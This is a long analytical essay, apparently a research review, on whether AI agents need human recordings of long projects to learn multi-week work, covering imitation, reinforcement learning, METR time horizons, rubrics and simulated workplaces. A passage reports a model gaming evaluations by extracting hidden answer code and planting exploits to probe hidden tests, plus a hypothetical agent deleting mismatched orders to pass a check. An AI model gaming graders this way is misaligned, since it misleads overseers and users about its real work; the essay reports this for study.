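The last row comes from *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used no reinforcement learning. Its system, TerminalHorizon, builds practice tasks automatically from descriptions of professional work. A separate agent attempts each task, and if it can skip work that the task was meant to require, the system rebuilds the task. The system also extends finished tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results. It produced 1,535 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each twice.

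These demonstrations are few but long, averaging 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 in nine similar collections. The resulting model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8% for a model that started from the same base and imitated 32,000 trajectories. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that reliability improves with the length of the demonstrated work but levels off at an intermediate length.

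Fine-tuning also seems to have taught the model to keep working for longer. On a research task with a 12-hour budget, the base model gave itself a high score on a test it had designed and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model kept experimenting, found that its measure missed part of the scene it was reconstructing, and finished with a 27% higher score on the hidden evaluation. Zou and colleagues chose this as one of a handful of cases to illustrate the effect, so we can't tell how typical it is.

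Many of the demonstrations were probably failures. The system kept 2,852 of about 3,070 attempts, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at half of a random sample of 100 tasks. If the sample was representative, well over a third of the kept attempts failed. They were evidently still useful, as were the wrong answers in Gandhi and colleagues' number puzzle.

If an agent needed 2,852 human recordings of projects like the migration, producing them would take nearly 700 years of engineers' work. A company might need far fewer if it explored alternatives around each recording, as Zhang and colleagues did.

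### Where a teacher's skill comes from

Many of these agents imitated a stronger model, which raises the question of how that model learned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have learned to work at a terminal from people's demonstrations, from another model's, or from its own attempts. Even if it imitated another model, the first model able to do such work had none to imitate. That first model must have learned from people's demonstrations, its own attempts, or both.

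Outsiders can seldom trace a real chain to its end. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 models runs to more than 50 pages but covers the training data in two paragraphs. A chain can end without a stronger teacher for the task at hand, as it did with Golubev and colleagues' agent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which selected its demonstrations from its own attempts. But that model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and some of the material used for that may have come from people.

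A chain that ended with people would not show that recordings of long projects are necessary. Few such recordings exist, so the people would mostly have demonstrated short tasks. If a model trained through that chain can do longer work, it must have learned to do so from something other than those demonstrations.

It could have got there in steps. A model that occasionally succeeds at tasks slightly beyond its usual range can learn to imitate those successes, then try something longer. The number of attempts each step takes depends on the pass rate. At Golubev and colleagues' pass rate of 9%, collecting 6,548 successful migrations would take about 73,000 attempts, or 730 billion tokens at 10 million per attempt. At 0.1%, it would take 65 trillion tokens. A developer would probably settle for fewer successes, but a model with a pass rate of zero would produce none, however much computing power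 the developer used.

At that point, recordings of people would have their strongest claim, though only until the first agent succeeds often enough to teach the others.

### What human authorship might add

None of these experiments trained an agent on recordings of weeks-long human projects, and none compared human demonstrations with model-written ones on the same tasks. Their results support using demonstrations in general, but they provide no evidence that a person has to write them.

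People may not even be the best teachers. Raoof and colleagues compared five models as teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks, but its students did worst, solving 21.7% of the software problems, while students of Kimi K2.5 solved 33.3%. A strong performer may leave out steps that a weaker student needs to see. An experienced engineer might do the same, for example by asking the finance department about its reports out of habit without explaining why.

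However, the agents in these experiments worked alone with a computer. Neither GLM-4.7 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to work with other people, such as a finance department that remembers it needs a report only when the report fails to arrive, so their demonstrations could hardly teach an agent to anticipate such needs. A test of what human recordings add would need tasks that involve other people, with the same starting model, the same reinforcement learning, and equal numbers of recordings by people and by models. The version histories from Kaggle competitions could support a smaller test. After imitating them, an agent should return more often to approaches it had set aside, and researchers could check whether it still did so after reinforcement learning.

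## How the leading agents were trained and how long they can work

The best commercial agents can do much longer tasks than the agents in these experiments. By November 2026, the strongest could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. If their developers managed this without recordings of people doing week-long work, that would be strong evidence that such recordings are unnecessary. METR has measured the agents' abilities in some detail, but the developers of the strongest ones publish little about their training.

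### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, in 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours long, because 6 is the square root of 4 × 9. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate.
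2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a 10-hour task, 50% at a 40-hour task and 20% at a 160-hour task.

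These are hours of human work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write code in one go, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task within a day. This speed matters for training because the complaint that a month of work yields only one result assumes that the agent takes as long as a person. An agent that did the engineers' part of the migration in five days would get its result sooner, except where it had to wait for customers, colleagues or the end of the month.

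METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily divide it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent with a long horizon therefore needs some ability to build on earlier work, which Motwani and colleagues' model did not learn from practice on individual word problems.

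An agent can have very different success rates on tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward could learn directly only from the tasks with mixed results.

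### A working week by November 2026

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The full title of its November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that depend on judgment, on which the models did worse.

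Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The migration takes 480 hours of engineers' work, or twelve 40-hour weeks. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach that length in about 13 months. The curve suggests that, with h at 40 hours and β at 1, an agent would already complete a 480-hour task about 8% of the time. A group of eight attempts would then contain at least one success 47% of the time, which would be enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

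This extrapolation goes well beyond the tasks METR has measured, and β = 1 is only illustrative. The migration is also less self-contained than METR's tasks. But the estimate casts doubt on the premise that success by chance is too rare, at least for long software tasks with a reliable grader and a current model as the starting policy. We can't tell from it whether private recordings helped that model reach its current ability.

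### How much error the estimates contain

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

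Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Models could therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier than it looked, but the range where difficulty barely changed ends well below the task lengths at issue now.

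Cheating is a more serious problem. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

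Reinforcement learning could encourage this kind of reward hacking. A horizon that counted such successes would partly measure skill at fooling graders. An agent with that skill might make the totals in the two databases match by deleting the orders that differ.

### A forecast that was too low

Ord's calculations gave some reason to expect progress to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for the recent faster growth continuing. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was about 15 to 40 hours.

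Cotra withdrew the forecast within two months. By then, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because only 19 of the software tasks took people longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, though it might not be possible to measure.

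The November figure of about a working week is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. It is still an eightfold increase, from five hours to about 40 in roughly a year, which is much faster than the trend since 2019. Cotra's January forecast was too low even though it allowed for some acceleration.

The faster growth weakens any argument that late rewards must have stopped progress by the time tasks took a few days. It doesn't refute Ord, whose claim concerned how much a model gains from a given increase in computing power. Developers may have achieved the faster growth with far more computing power, better algorithms or better data.

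### Easily checked work and everyday work

Agents have made the most progress on software that a program can easily check. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions). Such projects would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured horizons suggested. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years or decades on such tasks, provided the work required few new ideas. It forecast a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

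Length is probably not the main obstacle, since agents can manage some projects of this size. A compiler project includes thousands of small tests, so the agent can find most mistakes within minutes. Its training may also have given it plenty of practice at using such tests, and the finished project is easy to score. Much of the migration is similar, but no test would reveal the missing billing report.

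Epoch AI found a similar pattern in other measures of ability. It detected a recent acceleration in three of them, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. We would expect this if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. However, developers had also explicitly targeted these subjects and probably collected more expert data for them.

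Performance in everyday work seems to be much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use with a September horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he derived by converting scores on another index of ability into METR's measure. His ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compared the same models in both settings, the converted estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

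Part of this difference may arise because some requests are impossible, an objection Naam considers. If a quarter of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 used 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR made this judgment before GPT-6 Astra appeared, but errors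 of this kind would make a migration fail even if every command worked.

### Dividing a month into shorter pieces

Agents may not need a month-long horizon to do a month-long project. Cotra points out that human work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. Splitting the debugging of one failed test among several people doesn't help, because each step depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple game has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long project may benefit from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and several people can often finish it faster than one.

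If most long projects are like this, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work and others would do it, relying on written records so that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. A developer would then need to train agents only on tasks of about 80 hours, including planning and coordination.

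The migration would divide into six 80-hour pieces, and each would have to be very reliable. If each succeeded 80% of the time and nobody caught the failures, the whole project would succeed only 26% of the time.

Cotra doubts that the approach will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an overall understanding of it that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. In the migration, one agent could copy old orders while another changed the programs that write new ones. But if the planning agent left the billing report off its list, the project would fail even if every other agent did its job perfectly.

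### What developers disclose about training

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, describe their training in more detail than the leading American companies do. In technical reports from 2025, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team described training their models to imitate examples before the main reinforcement learning or between two rounds of it. In 2026, the American company Cursor described how it trained its coding model Composer 2. These models are older than those at the top of METR's latest chart.

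| Model | Training before the main reinforcement learning | Who or what produced the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Imitation of long worked solutions | Mostly an earlier Qwen model, with people checking some of the difficult cases |
| MiniMax-M1 | More text prediction, then imitation of long reasoning | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Imitation of tool use and of answers to general requests | Mostly Moonshot's own models, with some human writing and checking |
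| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | Mid-training that included agent trajectories, then a small warm start | Models produced the trajectories; source of the warm start not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Imitation of specialist models | Copies of DeepSeek's own base model, each trained by reinforcement learning in one field |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | More text prediction on code, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Not disclosed in detail |

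Moonshot's method for training Kimi K2 shows that people may have to demonstrate very little. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Other models then made requests as users, carried them out as agents, and judged which of the resulting trajectories to keep. People still designed the process and wrote the text that all these models originally learned from.

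To build V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including programming and web search. The specialists then produced demonstrations to train the final model, which went through more reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' distillation experiment also started with reinforcement learning and then passed on the result.

None of these developers describes collecting recordings of people doing projects that last weeks. Few say how long a training attempt can be. MiniMax-M1 could write up to 80,000 tokens per answer and GLM-4.5 up to 64,000, while the migration would take about 10 million. These limits don't show how long a project such a model could manage, because agents that summarise their earlier work can continue beyond a single answer.

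OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less. In the documents that accompanied their 2025 models, all three said they used reinforcement learning and listed broad categories of training data, such as public web pages, material licensed from other companies, and data from users or from people who worked for them. They did not say how many demonstrations their agents imitated, how long those were, or whether people or models produced them.

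### Whether private recordings could explain the horizons

Agents' horizons have reached a working week, although there is no public collection of full recordings of multi-week projects. The closest public material is the version histories from Kaggle competitions, which are only a partial record. The simplest explanation is that agents learned to work for a week from a mix of text, shorter demonstrations and their own attempts. This would fit the experiments in which models learned to solve longer chains of problems than any they had practised.

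Cost doesn't rule out the other explanation, that developers bought or made such recordings in private. Zou and colleagues trained their terminal agent on 2,852 demonstrations. The same number of 40-hour human recordings would take about 114,000 hours, or $11 million at $100 an hour. If the recordings were of projects like the migration, they would cost about $137 million at that rate. That is a lot for a research group, but a leading developer could afford it. The recordings could be made in a month if enough engineers worked at the same time.

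Developers may also have something close to recordings without paying anyone to make them. Programmers now work with coding agents for weeks on the same project. The logs contain their instructions, their corrections and the points where they abandoned a plan, and a company whose terms allowed it could train on them. The logs would omit a phone call from the finance department, but might well include the next message, in which the programmer tells the agent that it missed a report.

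Developers of open-weight models disclose more, but their models don't settle the matter. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that these models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He attributes the small gap to data, because a developer can collect answers from a rival's public service and train on them. If he is right, an open model could have learned a skill from a closed model's answers, and the closed model could have learned it from recordings that nobody outside the company has seen.

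The private explanation is less likely if it assumes that agents needed recordings as long as each task they learned, because developers would have had to double the length of their recordings every few months to keep up with the growth in how long agents can work. They could have done so, but none of the published recipes works that way. It seems more likely that human examples helped agents with particular skills and that practice extended how long they could work, though nobody outside the leading companies can check this.

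### What developers pay experts for

Developers still spend heavily on human expertise, so they evidently believe it adds something. Patel argues that they need huge numbers of expert trajectories in every field to give a model some chance of success before reinforcement learning begins. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply their work earn billions of dollars a year. The spending shows that developers find expert work worth the price, but it doesn't show that agents need it to learn. A developer racing its rivals would pay for expert work even if it only brought a given ability six months sooner. Much of the money also goes to things other than demonstrations, since Patel's list includes scoring guides and practice environments, both of which reinforcement learning uses. And recorded work doesn't always show how someone did it. Wired reported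 in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their current and past jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and code, so that it could compare its agents with people.

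## Projects that cannot be rerun or judged quickly

Agents have improved fastest at software tasks, which are also the easiest to practise. A developer can copy a program as often as needed, let an agent work on each copy, and score the results with tests within hours. Nobody can copy a jury, a company's customers or a finance department, and their judgements may take months. The optimistic argument assumes that long projects resemble Go in the ways that made reinforcement learning work there, which is least plausible for projects that depend on such judgements.

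### Checkable work that agents cannot replay

Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning requires work to be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable. Work is grindable if developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way. Models need this because they learn so little from each attempt.

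Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and apps as a person would. The result is easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't, yet agents improved at this more slowly than at programming. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel grants that progress was slow for other reasons too. For instance, models see less high-quality visual data in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

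Computer use is probably a weaker example now. Agents that browse websites, send email and buy things through a person's accounts have become consumer products, though that doesn't show they are as reliable as coding agents. Patel expected rapid progress once coding agents could build faithful copies of applications. If developers made progress that way, the improvement supports his explanation that what had been missing was something to replay.

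A copy of an application wouldn't help with his other examples, which include building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and getting a candidate elected. If a lawyer calls a surprise witness and wins, one would have to hold the trial many times with the witness and many times without to find out whether the witness made the difference. A developer can replay last year's prices for a trading agent, but the replay won't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders.

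| Work | Can a developer rerun it from the same point? | When does the result arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | Yes, exactly | Within minutes |
| Repairing a program that has tests | Yes | Within minutes or hours |
| Buying something on a website | Only on an imitation of the site | Within minutes |
| The four-week migration | The computer systems, but not the people | After up to a month |
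| A court case | No | After months or years |
| Building a business | No | After years |

### Forty years of updates

Each update usually has to wait for a round of rollouts to finish. If a rollout takes four weeks and training needs 500 updates, training takes 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. If the agent works 30 times faster than the engineers, each rollout takes about 22 hours and training takes about 15 months.

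| Updates | Rollouts of four weeks | An agent 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 200, as for DeepSWE | 15 years | 6 months |
| 500 | 38 years | 15 months |
| 10,400, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 800 years | 27 years |

The right-hand column assumes the agent never has to wait for anyone. Suppose 10% of the four weeks, or 2.8 days, is spent waiting for customers and colleagues. The agent finishes the rest in about 20 hours, but a rollout still takes 3.6 days and 500 updates take five years.

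More parallel attempts would not shorten this by much. Running a thousand migrations at once gives the training program a better estimate of which changes would help, so it can safely make a larger update. But all thousand agents have the same policy and tend to get stuck in the same places. If they nearly always choose the weekend copy, few of them get as far as comparing two live databases, and the model gets little practice at finding the time-zone error until an update has changed its plan. The model can learn some lessons only after it has learned others, and each takes at least one rollout.

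*Asynchronous updates* let the program train on rollouts as they finish, without waiting for a whole round. Suppose a developer starts a group of eight migrations every hour. The first group finishes after four weeks, and another finishes every hour after that. The program can then make 500 updates in the next three weeks, so the whole run takes seven weeks instead of 38 years.

But all of those 500 groups started before the first update, so during training the model would never begin a project with anything it had learned. A developer can send the newest policy to agents already at work, which improves their work in later weeks, but the result of a better decision in the first week still takes four weeks to appear.

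Outdated rollouts also distort the updates, because the policy gradient formula assumes that the current policy produced them. The standard correction multiplies each rollout's effect by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 actions, that ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that single rollout outweighs the others. Developers can cap the ratio, which keeps training stable but makes the correction less accurate.

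In his 2025 essay, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, named outdated rollouts and late rewards as the two bottlenecks for very long episodes, and considered late rewards the harder one. At the time, training on mathematics and programming produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and people were discussing episodes of 1 million to 100 million, a range that includes the migration. Lambert leaned slightly towards pessimism. He thought the research was starting to resemble complex robotics, where training a whole behaviour by reinforcement learning has not given the best results. The harder the problem, the less often an agent can attempt it or run attempts in parallel. He also worried that if the reward came at the end of millions of tokens, training could reinforce undesirable shortcuts that nobody would notice.

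Lambert also gave a reason to doubt his own pessimism. Researchers once expected mathematics to require rewards for each step, but simple rewards for the final answer worked better. Agents can now do tasks that take a person a working week, so some of his doubts about length look too strong. But developers can restart most of those tasks at will, and agents finish them much faster than people do, so success on them provides little evidence about work that actually takes a month.

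### Tasks that need judgment

Even short tasks can lack a clear result. METR added such tasks to its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had used something similar, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments called LMCA.

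Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR described results from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and results from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design can come close to METR's standard and still not be one METR would use.

There are only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, according to Faisal. The tasks also concern unclear feedback more than late feedback, since a researcher can read a proposed evaluation without waiting months. And they measure what current models can do, so a model that had hardly been trained on such work would do poorly even if it could learn it easily.

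*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives more exact figures for a related skill. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of the pairs, whereas another human researcher would agree in an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may hardly have done better than chance.

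But these are preferences between proposals, and they don't show which research would have turned out well. A developer could use them as a reward, and the model would learn to predict what researchers like. It would take years to find out whether that is the same as good judgment. Researchers' own judgment is just as slow to check, which is one reason to be careful about treating their choices as the correct answers.

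### Rebuilding software that already exists

One reply to Patel is that developers can train agents on substitutes for projects they can't rerun. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose one such substitute, *replication training*, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. The agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and writes its own version, and a grader checks whether the two behave identically. All three founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

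They argue that rebuilding a large program teaches an agent to follow instructions exactly, notice and repair earlier mistakes, and maintain the quality of its work through a project that would take a person about a month. The internet also has plenty of software to rebuild. They estimate that a person working around the clock, at five minutes per problem, would need about six years to finish the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1. Using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years of the same nonstop work. That is about 180,000 projects the size of the migration, far more than anyone could prepare by hand.

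Replication training uses things people made but needs no record of how they made them. If it works, that is a good argument that recordings are unnecessary for long software projects with a precise specification. Barnett and colleagues concede that writing good tests takes a lot of engineering, that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly, and that the resulting agents may still be poor at management and open-ended planning.

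Replication training would leave out the part of the migration where someone discovers that the billing report is needed. The old database is a reference implementation, so a grader could run every program on both databases, compare the output, and catch the missing report at once. But the agent has no need to discover the report if the specification lists it, and if the specification leaves it out, the agent has to think of asking someone, which it can't do in replication training because there is nobody to ask.

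### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

When no program can check the work, another model can grade it with a *rubric*, a list of conditions a good result should meet. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained this way on invented tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Reinforcement learning raised the starting model's average score on six sets of office tasks by 4.1 points, and its answers became 6.5% shorter.

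The wording of the conditions strongly affects what they accept. In one of the company's examples, the model writes a note asking a board to approve a forecast, though lawyers still need to clear parts of it. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" would reject good notes that use other words, while requiring only a useful update would accept notes that never mention the lawyers. The company instead asks whether the note separates what the board can approve now from what still needs clearance.

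A rubric lets a grader reward work before the project's outcome is known. For the migration, the grader could give credit in the first week for a list of everyone who uses the order data and what each of them needs at the end of the month. But whoever writes the rubric has to know that such a list matters. The grader would also be judging whether the plan looks sensible, which may differ from whether it works.

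Simulated workplaces try to reproduce the consequences as well. A developer could build an imitation company in which other models play the finance department and the customers, as models played the users in Kimi K2's training. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training agents for month-long jobs would require environments that last a month. A simulation can be shorter because the program can skip ahead whenever the agent is waiting. The simulated finance department can discover that its report is missing on the second day of real time, and the developer can run the same month again.

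Patel suggests that agents might eventually build such simulations themselves, which he calls "dreaming". He cites EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of simulated games for every step it takes in the real one. After two hours of playing an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for the same time. He regards the idea as much more speculative for the real world, which is far harder to simulate than a game.

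The weakness is that simulated colleagues behave as someone imagined they would. In Diplomacy, an agent trained only with copies of itself learned a style of play that didn't suit agents trained on human games, and an agent could similarly learn to satisfy a finance department unlike any real one. Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, for 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. Another reader thought developers would use closer to 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. If each rollout of the migration cost $10, running 10,000 would cost $100,000, which is expensive for one task but possible for a large developer.

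Greenblatt nevertheless doubts that better environments will produce a sudden jump in ability. Developers have been improving their environments all along, so past trends already include the gains from doing so. Time horizons have grown faster over the past year than their long-run trend, which is some evidence against his view, but outsiders can't tell how much of that growth came from environments.

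### Transfer from checkable tasks

Agents might not need to practise unrepeatable projects at all. According to Patel, the leading companies are betting that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, and that the model will apply them to projects unlike any it has practised. On this view, an agent with enough of this training could be sent to Texas in 1948 and give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate race than he could have given himself.

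Patel doubts that practice on short tasks necessarily carries over to long ones, though he considers the question open. He sees a hint of the problem in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was explaining a technical effect of how much text a model is given. Motwani and colleagues' model did get better at chains of problems longer than any it had practised.

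Transfer to a different kind of work is a harder test than transfer to a longer task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its index of general ability. So transfer has been incomplete so far. There has been some, though, because the designs that METR's staff judged got better within a year, and it is hard to see how a developer could have trained a model directly on METR's opinion of them.

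### Learning from real projects

A deployed agent gets the very experience that a simulator lacks. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to running models for users, and he thinks it wasteful that the models learn nothing permanent from this work. His preferred remedy is *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model with experience of a project teaches a copy of itself without it. For the migration it could work like this:

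1. The agent does the project for a real company. At the end of the month the finance department complains about the missing report, and the complaint becomes part of the text in front of the model.
2. The program has a fresh copy of the model, without that text, start the same kind of project.
3. The experienced model then acts as the teacher, as in other on-policy distillation. In the first week, the experienced model would favour asking finance about its reports, so the copy becomes more likely to ask.

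This needs no final score. The methods for dividing credit failed when an agent forgot to ask a question, because they had no step to blame. Here the model can learn about the omission from a single failed project, provided it draws the right lesson from the complaint. Simply imitating the whole record would be a poor substitute, as Patel points out, because people don't get better at a job by memorising a transcript of every day.

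He mentions a flaw that matters for long projects. Once the copy makes a mistake, it continues down a path the experienced model would never have taken, and feedback on the rest of the attempt is of little use. Having the experienced model rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards might fix this. A more basic difficulty is the shortage of data. Cursor has a model that learns from its users' behaviour, but it predicts only which edits people accept, and it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. No product yet learns something different from each user's few projects.

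Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent could work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and absorb what it learned. Someone would first have to trust the agent with a week of real work. Training on checkable tasks might make it good enough for that. If it doesn't, the agent can't get the experience it needs, and recordings of people are one way to bring it to that level.

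### What recordings can show about cause

People learn to run companies and court cases without repeating them thousands of times. They evidently learn more from each experience than models do, and models might learn some of what people know from recordings. This is a better argument for recordings than the length of the projects, because it applies where an agent can't get enough attempts of its own.

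But a recording shows only one path. The three engineers wrote to both databases and completed the move, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had stopped taking orders for five days and copied everything at once. Perhaps the customers would hardly have minded. A larger collection of recordings doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose a company collects 100 of them, and the choice of plan makes no difference to success:

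| Teams | Wrote to both databases | Copied everything at once | Success rate with either plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experienced teams | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 50 inexperienced teams | 10 | 40 | 40% |

Of the 50 projects that wrote to both databases, 36 (72%) succeeded, compared with 24 (48%) of the other 50. A model trained to predict success from the plan would predict a much higher chance of success for projects that write to both databases, even though the whole difference comes from experience. A developer with a simulator could give the same agent both plans and see that they work equally well.

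An agent can imitate a good team successfully without knowing what caused the team's success, because copying everything the team does includes copying the useful parts. It has trouble when circumstances change and it has to decide which parts to keep. A recording gives some clues, because it shows that the engineers dropped the weekend plan right after estimating that the copy would take five days. If they thought aloud, it also contains their stated reasons, which may not be the real ones.

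The people in the recording may not be very good at the work, either. The engineers missed the billing report, and an agent that imitated them faithfully would miss it too. In fields where results are late and ambiguous, it is hard to know whom to record, because a founder whose company succeeded may have made several bad decisions and been lucky.

Paper Instruments considered building its training tasks from records of real users directing agents, but decided against it. Letting a model retry the same work would have required reconstructing the exact state of the user's systems, which the paper judged possible with careful snapshots. Unstated preferences were a harder problem. A user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a reward based on that user's reaction would penalise an agent that reasonably ranked them by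 market value. A developer could still use such records for a warm start, since this objection is to using them for grading.

Lambert thinks a warm start is worth trying. He believes OpenAI carefully prepared the first trajectories for o1, and that hand-picked examples of the best work would certainly help agents too. He is less sure that reinforcement learning could then build on them for very long tasks.

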